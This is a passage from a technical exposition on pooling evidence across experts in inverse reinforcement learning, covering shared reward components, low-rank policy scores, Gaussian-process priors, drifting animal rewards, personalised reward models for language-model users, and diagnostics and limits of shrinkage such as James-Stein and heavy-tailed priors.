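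In Reacher, an arm moves its fingertip to one of six targets, but the method found twelve groups because it split the movements to each target by which way the elbow bent. Mone and colleagues consider this a strength, since it reveals strategies that the experimenters had not defined. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to pool evidence about rewards, because the true reward depended only on the distance from fingertip to target, and the method therefore separated demonstrations that had the same reward.

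This affected the inferred rewards. Mone and colleagues measured their distance from the true rewards on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The average distance was 0.71 for the twelve separate groups and 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which groups share a target. Demonstrations in different environments would pose a similar problem, because one reward can lead to very different behaviour when the walls or roads change.

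The main argument for grouping by behaviour is that it takes less computing time. Mone and colleagues estimate that a sampler that includes planning would need about 50 hours per iteration for 30,000 recorded steps, compared with about two hours in total for their method. They also tried a faster version of subgoal partitioning that doesn't plan, and its groups had almost no relation to the true goals. However, that version groups single steps, so this result is weak evidence about Choi and Kim's model, which groups whole demonstrations.

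The method gains speed by not computing a posterior over groupings. It assigns each demonstration to one group and pools completely within that group, so an uncertain assignment counts as much as a certain one. It also infers each group's reward independently of the other groups. The two elbow positions for one target share most of their reward, but neither this method nor a Dirichlet process with independent group rewards can use that overlap.

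## Building rewards from shared components

Two commuters may both hate crowded trains while only one of them minds changing lines. A prior with groups must either put them together and ignore the disagreement, or separate them and ignore what they have in common. A prior with shared components lets tasks overlap in part. Every reward is a weighted sum of k component reward functions f₁, …, f_k, which all tasks share, and each task has its own weights:

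r_m(s) = w_m1 f₁(s) + ⋯ + w_mk f_k(s)

A table of these rewards, with one row per task and one column per state, has low rank if the number of components, k, is small. With 100 tasks, 81 states and four components, the table has 8,100 entries but only 724 numbers to learn (400 weights and 324 component values). Grouping tasks is the special case in which each task has a weight of 1 on one component and 0 on the others.

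### Filling in a state that a task never visited

Suppose there are two components and four tasks in the corridor. The analyst knows each task's rewards exactly, except for the reward at cell 5 in task 4, because the expert in that task never went there.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
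| Task 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | ? |

In the first four cells, task 4's rewards equal those of task 1 plus twice those of task 2. The missing reward must therefore be 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. A Gaussian population without correlations between states would estimate it as the average of the other tasks' rewards in that cell, about 2.7, whatever task 4's expert did elsewhere.

Either tasks 1 and 2 or tasks 1 and 3 can serve as the two components here, and the missing reward is 5 in both cases. The data determine which rewards the components can produce but not which components produce them, so an analyst should be cautious about interpreting any single component.

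Shared components cannot fill every gap in the rewards. If task 4's expert had visited only cells 3 and 4, the rewards there would determine task 4's weight on task 1's row but not its weight on task 2's row, because task 2's row is zero in both cells. If only task 1's expert had visited cell 5, we could not tell what task 2's row contributes there. Each task's expert has to visit states that distinguish the components, and each state has to be visited by experts whose tasks have sufficiently different weights.

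Demonstrations also don't determine rewards exactly. An unknown constant in each task's reward adds one more component, equal to 1 in every cell. Reward shaping is a bigger problem because the potential can differ between tasks in every state, which can turn a low-rank table into a full-rank one without changing anyone's behaviour.

### Squared penalties as Gaussian priors

If all weights and component values have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance 1/λ, the log posterior is

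Σ_m log P(d_m | r_m) − (λ/2)[Σ w_mj² + Σ f_j(s)²] + constant

Maximising it means fitting the demonstrations with a squared penalty on the weights and the components. The analyst can therefore get the benefit of shared components through ordinary optimisation, without computing a posterior.

With one task, one state and one component, r = wf, and this prior's penalty for a given r is smallest when w and f both have size √|r|. The penalty is then λ|r|, which pulls small rewards all the way to zero, whereas the squared penalty from a Gaussian prior on the rewards themselves would only shrink them. For a whole table of rewards, the smallest penalty is λ times the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values (the strengths of its independent components). The estimate can therefore drop weak components altogether, and k is only an upper limit on their number.

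A point estimate doesn't include uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the reward for task 4 came from that task's expert or from the other tasks.

*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) uses a Gaussian prior for the components and a Laplace prior for the weights. The Laplace prior makes many of the estimated weights exactly zero, so each task uses only a few components. For example, a household robot that has learned to load a dishwasher might reuse its penalty for dropping things when it learns to set the table.

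Their algorithm handles tasks one at a time. It first fits the new task alone, which gives an estimate r̂ of the reward parameters and the curvature H of the negative log-likelihood around it. It then chooses the weights that minimise

(r̂ − Σ_j w_j f_j)′ H (r̂ − Σ_j w_j f_j) + μ Σ_j |w_j|

where μ sets the strength of the Laplace prior, and finally updates the components. Where the demonstrations carry no information, the curvature is zero, so departing from r̂ costs nothing and the components fill the gap. The cost of adding a task doesn't grow with the number of earlier tasks. However, the earlier weights stay fixed while the components change, so a later task can spoil the reward for an earlier one. Mendez and colleagues therefore recommend refitting a task's weights before using its reward again, which takes little computation.

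### Low rank in the policy instead of the reward

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) moved the low-rank assumption from the rewards to the policies. In one of its examples, a planner wants to know how commuters will change their routes when a train line closes, although each commuter has used only part of the network.

For each task, state and action, they define a score:

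θ_m(s, a) = log π_m(a | s) − log π_m(a₀ | s)

where a₀ is a fixed reference action. In the corridor, with "left" as the reference, the score of "right" is the logarithm of the odds of stepping right. The assumption is that the table of scores has rank k. It doesn't follow from a low rank of the rewards, as three softmax experts with c = 1 show:

| Reward | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
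|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 5 | 0.66 | 1.39 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| 1 in cell 1 | −0.90 | −1.71 | −1.54 | −1.39 | −0.66 |
| 1 in both | −0.90 | −1.71 | 0.00 | 1.71 | 0.90 |

The reward in the last row is the sum of the other two rewards, but the scores in that row are not a weighted sum of the scores in the first two, because an expert who likes both ends heads for the nearer one. Tran and colleagues accept that low-rank scores are an approximation, which they consider plausible when tasks share an environment and subgoals.

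The scores depend only on choice probabilities, so an analyst can check from observed choices how many components are needed. Reward shaping does not change the scores, so it cannot raise their rank. Calculating the rewards with the scores also takes little compute.

Like Cao and colleagues, Tran and colleagues study an expert whose policy does not determine the value v(s) of each state. They determine v by assuming that the average reward over actions in each state, under a known distribution, is a known number g(s), the same for every task. The reward is then a linear function of the log-policy plus a constant. The computationally intensive step needs to run only once per component, and each task's reward is a weighted sum of the results. With 128 tasks and four components, that step runs four times instead of 128.

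The saving requires a further approximation. A log-probability equals the score minus a normalising term, which differs between tasks and need not have low rank. The experiments leave this term out, although the theory includes it. In 12 comparisons, the version with the term did better in five, the version without it did better in five, and two showed no clear difference.

The assumption about average rewards is more worrying. Rewards that depend only on the state satisfy it only if they are the same for every task, so the rewards of experts who want opposite ends of the corridor violate it. A shaped version of these rewards would satisfy it and explain the experts' behaviour in the open corridor equally well. But as the locked door example showed, a shaped reward can give wrong predictions in a new environment, and Tran and colleagues want to use the learned rewards in new environments.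 They name relaxing this assumption as future work.

### The coverage condition and the error rate

Let d_ms be the share of observations that come from task m in state s, and let Δ be a possible error in the table of scores. The coverage coefficient c₀ is the smallest value of

Σ d_ms ‖Δ_ms‖² / Σ ‖Δ_ms‖²

over all errors that the low-rank estimator could plausibly make, where Δ_ms contains the errors for all actions of task m in state s. The condition is that c₀ is positive. If it is zero, some such error changes nothing that anyone observed.

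Tran and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the square root of the summed squared errors in the scores is at most of the order

(1/c₀) √(k ν log(2(M + |S||A|)/δ) / n)

for a large enough number of observations n. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ν is larger when the observations concentrate on a few tasks or states. Halving the error takes four times as many observations.

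If every task visits every state equally often, c₀ is 1/(M|S|). Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound on the mean squared error per score is then k(M + |S|)/n, compared with M|S|/n for separate fits. For 128 tasks, 81 states and four components, this is about a twelvefold reduction. The bound doesn't predict the size of the error, though, because its constant exceeds 8,000 even with two actions and scores no larger than 1.

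The guarantee can hold even when a task never visits some state. Tran and colleagues give an example with two tasks and two states, where nobody observes task 2 in state 2. The example is easy because task 2's expert acts at random in both states and task 1's expert acts at random in state 2.

Other gaps are harder to cover. For a single missing score, the definition of c₀ requires at least that (1 − p)(1 − q) > 0.9, where p and q are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly the task and the state influence the components. If the entries in the table with the missing reward are read as scores, p and q are both 2/3, so the guarantee doesn't apply, even though simple arithmetic gives the missing number. The average of p over all tasks is k/M, so with four components, a typical task can meet the requirement only if there are more than 40 tasks. If the expert visits the state rarely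 instead of never, c₀ is positive but tiny, and the bound is very loose.

In the deletion experiment, Tran and colleagues tested whether it matters which tasks the visits to a state come from, and not only how many visits there are. For selected states, they deleted increasing numbers of observations from the tasks that contributed most to the main direction of variation there. In control states, they deleted equally many observations without choosing particular tasks, and in a third set of states they deleted none. After refitting, the error along the targeted direction grew steadily with the number of observations deleted. Targeted deletion caused more error than the control deletion, and the extra error was concentrated in that direction.

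### Results in three simulated environments

The main experiments used a driving simulator (Highway), a grid of four rooms with coloured objects (FourRooms) and a recommender system whose users tire of a topic after enough clicks (RecSim). The table shows results with 128 tasks, measured as the correlation between a task's inferred and true rewards in states visited in other tasks but not in the task itself. The last column shows results for an adaptation of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method with four groups.

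| Environment | Decisions per task | Shared components | Separate fits | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| FourRooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| FourRooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| RecSim | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| RecSim | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Shared components helped most when there was little data per task or, as in RecSim, when each user left large parts of the environment unexplored. On Highway, groups did about as well as components, so the evidence for preferring components comes from the other two environments. Fitting each task separately also did nearly as well on Highway with 10,000 decisions per task, but not in the other environments.

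Learning the components from 128 tasks instead of 8 hardly changed accuracy on those tasks, but it helped with new ones. When Tran and colleagues kept the learned components fixed and fitted only the new tasks' weights, correlations were about 0.15 higher with components from 128 tasks than with components from 8.

They tested predictions in a changed environment only in RecSim, by showing users fewer items from their favourite topic. Policies based on shared components did not get measurably worse as users spent more time in states they had never visited. Two methods that fitted each user separately lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return for every additional 10 per cent of time in such states.

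All three environments are synthetic, and their true rewards were weighted sums of four features, matching the number of components in the model. Choosing too few components made the results gradually worse and too many did little harm, so the exact number isn't critical. It is still unknown whether real commuters or viewers have preferences of this form.

### Stating the covariance between tasks

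An analyst may know in advance which tasks resemble each other. A multitask Gaussian process can express this through a table B with one row and one column per task:

Cov[r_m(s), r_l(s′)] = B_ml K(s, s′)

K measures how similar two states are, and B measures how similar two tasks are. Under this prior, experts are exchangeable only if they all have the same variance and every pair has the same covariance. An analyst studying three flying instructors and ten pupils could set a high covariance within each group and a lower one between the groups.

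Shared components are a special case of a prior that relates rewards through a covariance matrix B. If the weights are fixed and each component is an independent draw from a Gaussian process with covariance K, then B_ml = Σ_j w_mj w_lj. In the table with the missing reward, task 4 has a correlation of 0.45 with task 1, 0.89 with task 2 and 0.95 with task 3. An unrestricted B for 32 people has 528 separate entries, so components are also a way to estimate B from limited data.

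In *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009) use the exchangeable version, in which all subjects share one Gaussian population with an unknown mean and covariance. Their data came from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, who each judged 576 pairs of sound samples by quality. For each person, they estimated the population mean and covariance from the others in the same hearing group and used the resulting Gaussian as that person's prior.

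The learned prior predicted clearly better than a flat one after few comparisons. The two disagreed on at most about 15 per cent of the test comparisons, and the learned prior was right on at most about 80 per cent of those, so its accuracy was at most about 9 percentage points higher. Birlutiu and colleagues split the subjects by hearing manually, and suggest automatic clustering as an improvement.

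*Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2012) combines Gaussian processes with a small number of dimensions shared across many users. The model can also include known features of the users, so it can treat people of similar age or background as more alike before they make any choices.

### Rewards that drift over time

One expert at different times can be treated like several related experts. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at time t as a weighted sum of "goal maps", which are components that assign a reward to each place. The weights follow a random walk:

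r_t(s) = w_t1 f₁(s) + ⋯ + w_tk f_k(s), with w_tj = w_(t−1)j + ε and ε ~ N(0, σ²)

Ashwood and colleagues build the reward at each time step from k goal maps, whose weights change over time. In their simulated 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps, two maps and their weights take 150 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every time and place would take 1,250. The prior makes the weights of neighbouring steps similar. Weights h steps apart differ with variance hσ², so nearby times share more evidence than distant ones. They compute the most probable weights and maps in turn, and choose k and σ by how well the model predicts held-out trajectories.

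With 200 simulated trajectories, the method accurately recovered the two true maps and their changing weights. But a model with three maps predicted the held-out trajectories as well as one with two, so the data did not determine the number of components.

They then applied it to 20 mice that moved freely in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for seven hours. For the ten thirsty mice, which had access to a water port, they inferred "water" and "home" maps. For the other ten, which were not thirsty and had no water port, they inferred an "explore" map, with reward spread more widely through the labyrinth.

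The model makes two strong assumptions about the mice. At every step, it computes the policy as if the present reward would last forever, so a modeled mouse never plans for the thirst it will feel later. The weights also depend only on the time since the start of a trajectory, and all trajectories in a fit share them, so the fit averages over differences between individual mice and between the first hour and the last. Because the weights include the inverse temperature, an animal that becomes careless looks the same as one that wants everything less.

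Goals may also change abruptly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found that a step function describes changes in animals' intentions better than a smooth drift. This brings the model closer to one that assigns each period of behaviour to a discrete group. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets both the reward and the policy depend on what the animal did before. On real animal data, its model outperformed models without this dependence.

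### Priors learned by neural networks

When rewards depend on images or robot positions, components and covariances are hard to write down. In 2019, two groups proposed learning the prior from earlier tasks instead.

Kelvin Xu and colleagues learned a starting point for a reward network that adapts to a new task in a single gradient step. The starting point acts much like a population mean. In the Gaussian model for one unknown number, a gradient step of size h from μ gives

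û = μ + (hn/s²)(ȳ − μ)

where ȳ is the average of the expert's n measurements and s² is their noise variance. This is the shrinkage formula with a weight of hn/s² on the expert's own data. The step size takes the place of the population's variance.

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to compute the reward from the state, the action and a hidden variable for the task. The hidden variable plays the role of the component weights, but the network can combine it with the state in any way, not just by a weighted sum. A second network estimates the hidden variable from a demonstration. In simulated control tasks, one demonstration was enough to infer the reward of a new task with a similar structure.

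Such methods usually need to interact with the environments of all the training tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, published in July 2026, dropped this requirement. Their learner has a few demonstrations of the target task and many of related tasks, but can practise only in the target environment. Its reward has two parts:

d(s_t, a_t) + λ[p(s_t) − p(s_{t+1})]

The first part, d, comes from a network that estimates whether an action fits the task shown in a given demonstration. Training this network on all the tasks transfers knowledge to the target. The second part rewards the agent for getting closer to states that the expert visited, where p estimates the remaining distance. This is nearly reward shaping, so it mainly helps the agent return to those states after a mistake.

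On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded in 81.2 per cent of attempts on average. The best competing method for each task averaged 24.7 percentage points lower. The 2019 method of Yu and colleagues reached 11.0 per cent, but it had a fixed training budget, and training on many environments takes a lot of practice. The result shows that their method is an inefficient way to learn one task, but it doesn't show that the prior is bad.

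In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks in the training data from two to four improved the results, but increasing it to eight brought no further improvement. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, the new method averaged 85 per cent on five tasks and three simpler methods averaged 70 per cent, a difference its developers no longer consider a clear advantage. Unlike a Bayesian prior, the method doesn't provide a measure of uncertainty about the reward.

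### Reward models for users of language models

Developers train language models with reward models, which are networks that score responses in place of human judges. A reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses, rather than from demonstrations. As with the earlier camera and yogurt choices, the choice model is a softmax without planning, and different users may want different things.

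In November 2026, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, combined shared components with a population average. A pretrained reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, and each component is a direction in that space. The weights of user m are

w_m = w̄ + δ_m

where w̄ is common to all users and δ_m is personal. Squared penalties apply to the resulting population reward and to the personal deviations from it. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) had used the same idea with demonstrations, drawing each task's reward around a baseline reward that the demonstrator has in every task.

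Eldagla and colleagues first created 60 artificial users with known and often opposed preferences. A single reward for all of them predicted 52 per cent of held-out choices, while personal rewards predicted 91 per cent. The method can therefore find strong personal differences when they exist.

The next experiments used real comparisons from 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and 1,029 PRISM users, with far fewer each. In both datasets, a user's own reward predicted that user's choices no better than a randomly chosen other user's reward. On Community Alignment, setting every personal term δ_m to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing the penalty on δ_m or keeping only the users with the most data made no difference. For new users with five comparisons each, fitting a personal term lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The population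 reward alone was about 3 points more accurate than the pretrained model.

People may still want different things from a language model. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference signal to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so there were enough comparisons to detect a strong signal. But they added the signal directly to the numbers that represent the responses. Those numbers come from a model trained to predict a single reward, which may have discarded much of what people disagree about. The test couldn't detect that loss, and Eldagla and colleagues don't rule out weaker preferences or ones encoded differently.

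In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (May 2026), Sun, Xu and Wei infer a new person's reward without fitting anything for that person. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes a few of the person's comparisons as input and predicts the next choice. Its training on data from many other people serves as the prior.

They prove that this can leave an error that no number of comparisons removes. Suppose that the two responses in every comparison differ by 1 in a single feature, and that a person with preference strength u picks the response with more of that feature with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Their transformer counts each choice as +1 or −1, averages the choices, and multiplies the average by a fixed number to estimate u. As comparisons are added, the average approaches tanh(u/2), which is 0.46 for u = 1 and 0.96 for u = 4. A multiplier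 of 2.16 gives the right estimate for u = 1, but it gives 2.09 for u = 4, so the predicted probability is 0.89 instead of 0.98.

Sun and colleagues remove the error by also giving the transformer each person's response time, which tends to be shorter when the preference is strong. They describe the problem as a limit of binary choices that applies even to expressive transformers, but their proof is for a transformer with a single linear layer. In the example, the formula u = 2 artanh(average) recovers both strengths exactly from the choices alone, so a network that can learn this curve wouldn't need response times.

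## Testing whether pooling helps or harms

Eldagla and colleagues compared personal rewards with a single population reward on choices that neither model had seen, and found that the personal rewards added nothing. The same comparison is a good first test of any prior that relates experts. Three further checks help explain its result, but none of these four tests can replace a test in a changed environment.

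### Comparing three fits on held-out demonstrations

The analyst holds out at least one whole demonstration from each expert and fits the rest three times, with no pooling, partial pooling and complete pooling. Each fit's score is the average log-probability it assigns to the held-out actions. The unpooled fits need a sensible prior too, or partial pooling may score higher only because they lacked one. Averaging the action probabilities over posterior draws, as Liu and Zhang did for yogurt purchases, is also better than using the policy for the mean reward, which leaves out the remaining uncertainty.

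| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Partial pooling is best | The experts are related but different, and their own data are too few |
| Separate fits do equally well | The experts are unrelated, or their demonstrations are long enough without help |
| Separate fits are best | The population distribution has the wrong shape or is too narrow |
| Complete pooling does equally well | The experts are alike, or the data are too few to show how they differ |
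| Complete pooling is best | The hyperprior makes the population too wide, or the sampler has not converged |

The same scores can also be used to compare different population models. On the yogurt data, a single Gaussian scored −0.725, slightly better than a mixture of Gaussians (−0.735) or a Dirichlet process (−0.741), so there was no sign that modelling groups would help.

An average score can depend on very few experts, so it helps to look at the difference in score for each expert as well. Liu and Zhang's best version of TabPFN scored −0.648, clearly better than the hierarchical model, but five of the 98 consumers accounted for about 91 per cent of the gap. For the median consumer, the two methods predicted the same number of purchases correctly.

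### Leaving out a whole expert

In the first check, the prediction for an expert combines that expert's own data with evidence from the others. To see what the others contribute, the analyst can leave out everything one expert did, fit the model to the rest, and score the missing demonstrations by

log ∫ P(d_m | r) p(r | all other demonstrations) dr

The standard of comparison is the same score under the prior alone, before the model has seen any expert.

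Suppose ten experts act in the corridor, seven who want the right end and three who want the left, and the prior is the Dirichlet process with α = 1 used earlier. Each expert starts in cell 3 and takes two steps towards its goal. The prior alone gives any such demonstration a probability of 0.26. Conditioning on the other nine experts' demonstrations raises this to 0.46 for an expert who wants the right end and lowers it to 0.19 for one who wants the left. Pooling therefore improves the average log score by 0.28 but worsens the score of all three experts in the minority. An observer who saw these experts' own steps would soon correct the error, but one who acts before seeing any of them will usually be wrong about which end they want.

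If pooling doesn't improve any expert's score, the model hasn't captured anything that the experts share. If one expert's score is far below the rest, that expert may belong to a different population, such as a student pilot grouped with flying instructors. Low scores for all experts in the same few states suggest a mistake in the model of the environment or of planning.

### Comparing simulated experts with real ones

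The third check repeats the simulation used earlier to choose the hyperprior, but draws ψ from its posterior. The analyst then compares how much the simulated experts differ from one another with how much the real experts do. The simulation must draw new rewards given ψ. Simulations from the fitted r_m would resemble the data even if ψ were badly wrong, because each r_m was fitted to its own expert's data.

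Suppose that 20 experts each take 16 steps from cell 3, and 70 per cent of the steps go right. If the experts were identical, the share of right steps would vary between them with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If 70 per cent of the experts always stepped right and the rest never did, the standard deviation would be 0.46. An observed standard deviation of 0.30 would rule out complete pooling. With only one step per expert, the standard deviation is 0.46 in both cases, so this check also needs repeated steps from each expert.

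If the simulated experts are more alike than the real ones, this suggests that the model pools too strongly, or too weakly if they differ more. Comparing only the standard deviations can miss a population with the wrong shape. For example, if the real experts form two opposed camps, a Gaussian population may match their overall spread but place many experts between the camps, where there are none. Counting the real and simulated experts who step right in 40 to 60 per cent of cases would reveal this mismatch.

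### Refitting with a wider and a narrower hyperprior

The last of the four checks shows how much of the answer comes from the hyperprior. The table uses the earlier Gaussian example, with s² = 4 and an expert whose own average is 3 units above a known population mean. It shows how far the pooled estimate is from that mean for three fixed values of τ.

| Assumed τ | One measurement | Sixteen measurements |
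|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 2.92 |

With one measurement, the estimate depends mostly on τ. With sixteen, it still changes a lot if τ is very small. The estimate from a full hierarchical model with many experts would change less, because the data also inform τ.

The analyst should compare the resulting policies as well as the rewards. If both hyperpriors lead to the same policy in the environment where the inferred reward will be used, the choice between them does little harm there. If the policies differ, the analyst should report the whole range of results.

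### Why good predictions do not certify a reward

A model can pass all four checks and still have the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why this is often harmless in the environment where the observer learned the reward. If the softmax model is right, all the rewards that the observer cannot distinguish using behaviour alone rank the possible policies in the same order, so any of them is safe to optimise there. In a different environment, these rewards can rank the policies differently.

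In the earlier example of the shaped reward and the locked door, no held-out demonstration in the open corridor can separate the shaped reward from the true one. But behind the locked door, the actions of an expert in cell 3 who only wants to reach cell 5 have an average log-probability of −0.69 under the true reward and −1.02 under the shaped one.

A stronger test is to fit the rewards in one environment, plan again under changed dynamics, and score the predictions against what the experts do there. Tran and colleagues judge their rewards by replanning this way, but their deletion experiment tests only whether the data cover the right states. A changed environment can also distinguish experts who behaved identically in the first one. Real data sometimes contain suitable changes, such as a closed road or a new timetable.

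A correct reward can fail such a test, because the experts may not know that the door is locked. A reward that passes may still do badly elsewhere. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that some environments amplify even small errors in a reward, so nobody can bound the loss in an unknown environment. The test environment should therefore resemble the one where the reward will be used.

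### The unusual expert

Even when the population model is exactly right, pooling harms some experts. Take τ² = 1, s² = 4 and one measurement per expert, with a known population mean μ. The weight w on an expert's own measurement is 0.2. For an expert whose true value is u, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is

w² s² + (1 − w)² (u − μ)²

For an expert three standard deviations from the mean, pooling gives an error of 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 9 = 5.92, where the first term is noise and the second is bias. A separate fit has an error of 4. Averaged over the whole population, the error of pooling is 0.80.

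The bias can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose μ is 1.54, so a typical expert in cell 3 steps right with probability 0.82. An expert whose value is three units lower, at −1.46, steps right with probability 0.19. The pooled estimate for this expert averages 0.94, which corresponds to stepping right with probability 0.72.

For n measurements, pooling increases the expected error of every expert farther from the mean than √(2τ² + s²/n). With one measurement, this distance is 2.45 standard deviations, and 1.4 per cent of a Gaussian population lie beyond it. With sixteen measurements, the distance falls to 1.5 standard deviations and the share rises to 13 per cent, but the harm is smaller in absolute terms. An expert three standard deviations from the mean then has an expected error of 0.52 with pooling and 0.25 without it.

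### What the James-Stein result guarantees

A famous result in statistics seems to promise that shrinkage always helps. In 1961, James and Stein proposed an estimator that learns the amount of shrinkage from the data. For M experts and measurements with variance v, it is

û_m = μ + [1 − (M − 2)v/S] (ȳ_m − μ), where S = Σ(ȳ_m − μ)²

Here μ can be any initial guess. With Gaussian noise and at least three experts, the expected total squared error is lower than that of separate fits whatever the true values are, even if the experts are unrelated. If all the true values equal μ, this error is 2v instead of Mv.

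The guarantee covers only the total expected error across experts. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, warn that one expert's expected error can reach about M/4 times that of a separate fit. This can happen when one expert is far from an otherwise similar group. The guarantee also requires that the amount of shrinkage be computed from the data with this formula. A fixed τ that is much too small can increase even the total error. The theorem also doesn't cover softmax choices.

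Whether total error is the right measure depends on the purpose. Efron distinguishes interest in individual inferences from interest in overall accuracy. A transport planner who wants to predict total traffic can accept large errors about a few commuters, but a doctor advising one patient needs to be right about that patient.

### Limiting the shrinkage

Efron and Morris proposed a compromise that pools as usual but limits how far the estimate can move from the expert's own data. One version is

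û_m = ȳ_m − (1 − w) × (ȳ_m − μ, cut off at ±L)

If L is one standard deviation of ȳ_m, which is √5 in the example, the error for the expert at three standard deviations falls from 5.92 to 4.28, but the average error over the population rises from 0.80 to 1.28. The error for a single expert is at most 7.2, however unusual the expert is, whereas with ordinary shrinkage it has no upper limit.

Efron and Morris tested limits of this kind on the 18 baseball players from the first section. They had deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew to be exceptional. One limit reduced the largest possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the player's raw average, while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in error from shrinkage. It raised Clemente's estimate from 0.290 to 0.351, close to the 0.346 he hit over the rest of the season.

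The same limit made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and later hit 0.316. Full shrinkage gave him 0.244 and limited shrinkage 0.218. Nobody could tell from the players' first 45 times at bat that Clemente's good start reflected his ability while Munson's bad start was mostly bad luck. Compared with full shrinkage, the stricter limit raised total error by about 16 per cent, while a milder limit lowered it by about 10 per cent, giving the lowest total error of all.

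A reward has many entries, so the limit on shrinkage must work for vectors. *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) applies the limit to the overall distance between an expert's estimate and the average, measured in standard deviations. In its three-entry example, a limit of 1.52 loses 10 per cent of the average reduction in error from pooling. Because the limit applies to the whole vector, an expert who is unusual in one state gets less shrinkage in every state, including those where pooling would have helped.

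### Populations with heavy tails

The other common remedy is to change the population distribution. With a Gaussian population and Gaussian noise, an expert far from the mean gets an estimate that neither the population nor the expert's own data support. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* describes this conflict and credits Dawid with showing in 1973 how heavy-tailed distributions can resolve it. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) recommends heavy-tailed priors that give nearly the same answers as Gaussian priors when there is no conflict.

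Suppose ψ is a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and scale 1, which gives unusual experts much higher probability than a Gaussian does. For an expert whose sixteen measurements average 3 units above the mean, the most probable value is 2.70, compared with 2.40 under the Gaussian. With a single measurement of 3, the most probable value is 0.53, slightly lower than the Gaussian's 0.60. One measurement this noisy is weak evidence that an expert is unusual, so the Student-t pulls the estimate toward the mean about as strongly as the Gaussian does.

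Very heavy tails in the population distribution can make the posterior mean infinite for a softmax expert. This happens under a Cauchy population when the expert has only ever stepped right. A Student-t distribution with a few degrees of freedom avoids this.

### Few direct studies of harmful pooling

Machine learning researchers usually call harmful pooling negative transfer. Many studies examine it in general, but few deal with inverse reinforcement learning directly. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), for instance, cites work on overcoming negative transfer, but that work is about multi-task learning in general. Much of the evidence on pooling rewards comes from comparisons with complete pooling, such as the simulations in which a single-reward model got worse as tasks were added. These comparisons show that ignoring differences is harmful, but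 not how often a reasonable hierarchical model does worse than separate fits.

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) lists remedies from multi-task learning, such as weighting the tasks or learning how closely they are related. It reports that models trained on many languages can do worse than models trained on one, especially for languages with plenty of data. Experts with long demonstrations also have plenty of data, so they have the least to gain from pooling, and it makes sense to check their scores first.

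*Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill, 2013) presents an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning that is formally guaranteed to need, even in the worst case, only about as much experience per task as a learner that treats each task alone. A similar guarantee would be harder to obtain for inferred rewards, because a reinforcement learner receives rewards and can notice when knowledge from an earlier task is wrong, whereas an observer never sees the expert's reward.

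### An error that all the experts share

Pooling reduces errors that differ between experts, because they partly cancel. It cannot reduce an error in the observer's model of how people choose if that error affects everyone in the same way. Suppose such an error raises every measurement of every expert by b = 1. The population mean and each pooled estimate then also rise by 1, whatever the weight w. The bias adds b² = 1 to every squared error, whether there are 20 experts or 2,000.

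More experts also make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. With τ² = 1, s² = 4 and one measurement per expert, the posterior standard deviation of μ is 0.5 for 20 experts and 0.05 for 2,000, so the true mean is 2 standard deviations from the estimate in the first case and 20 in the second.

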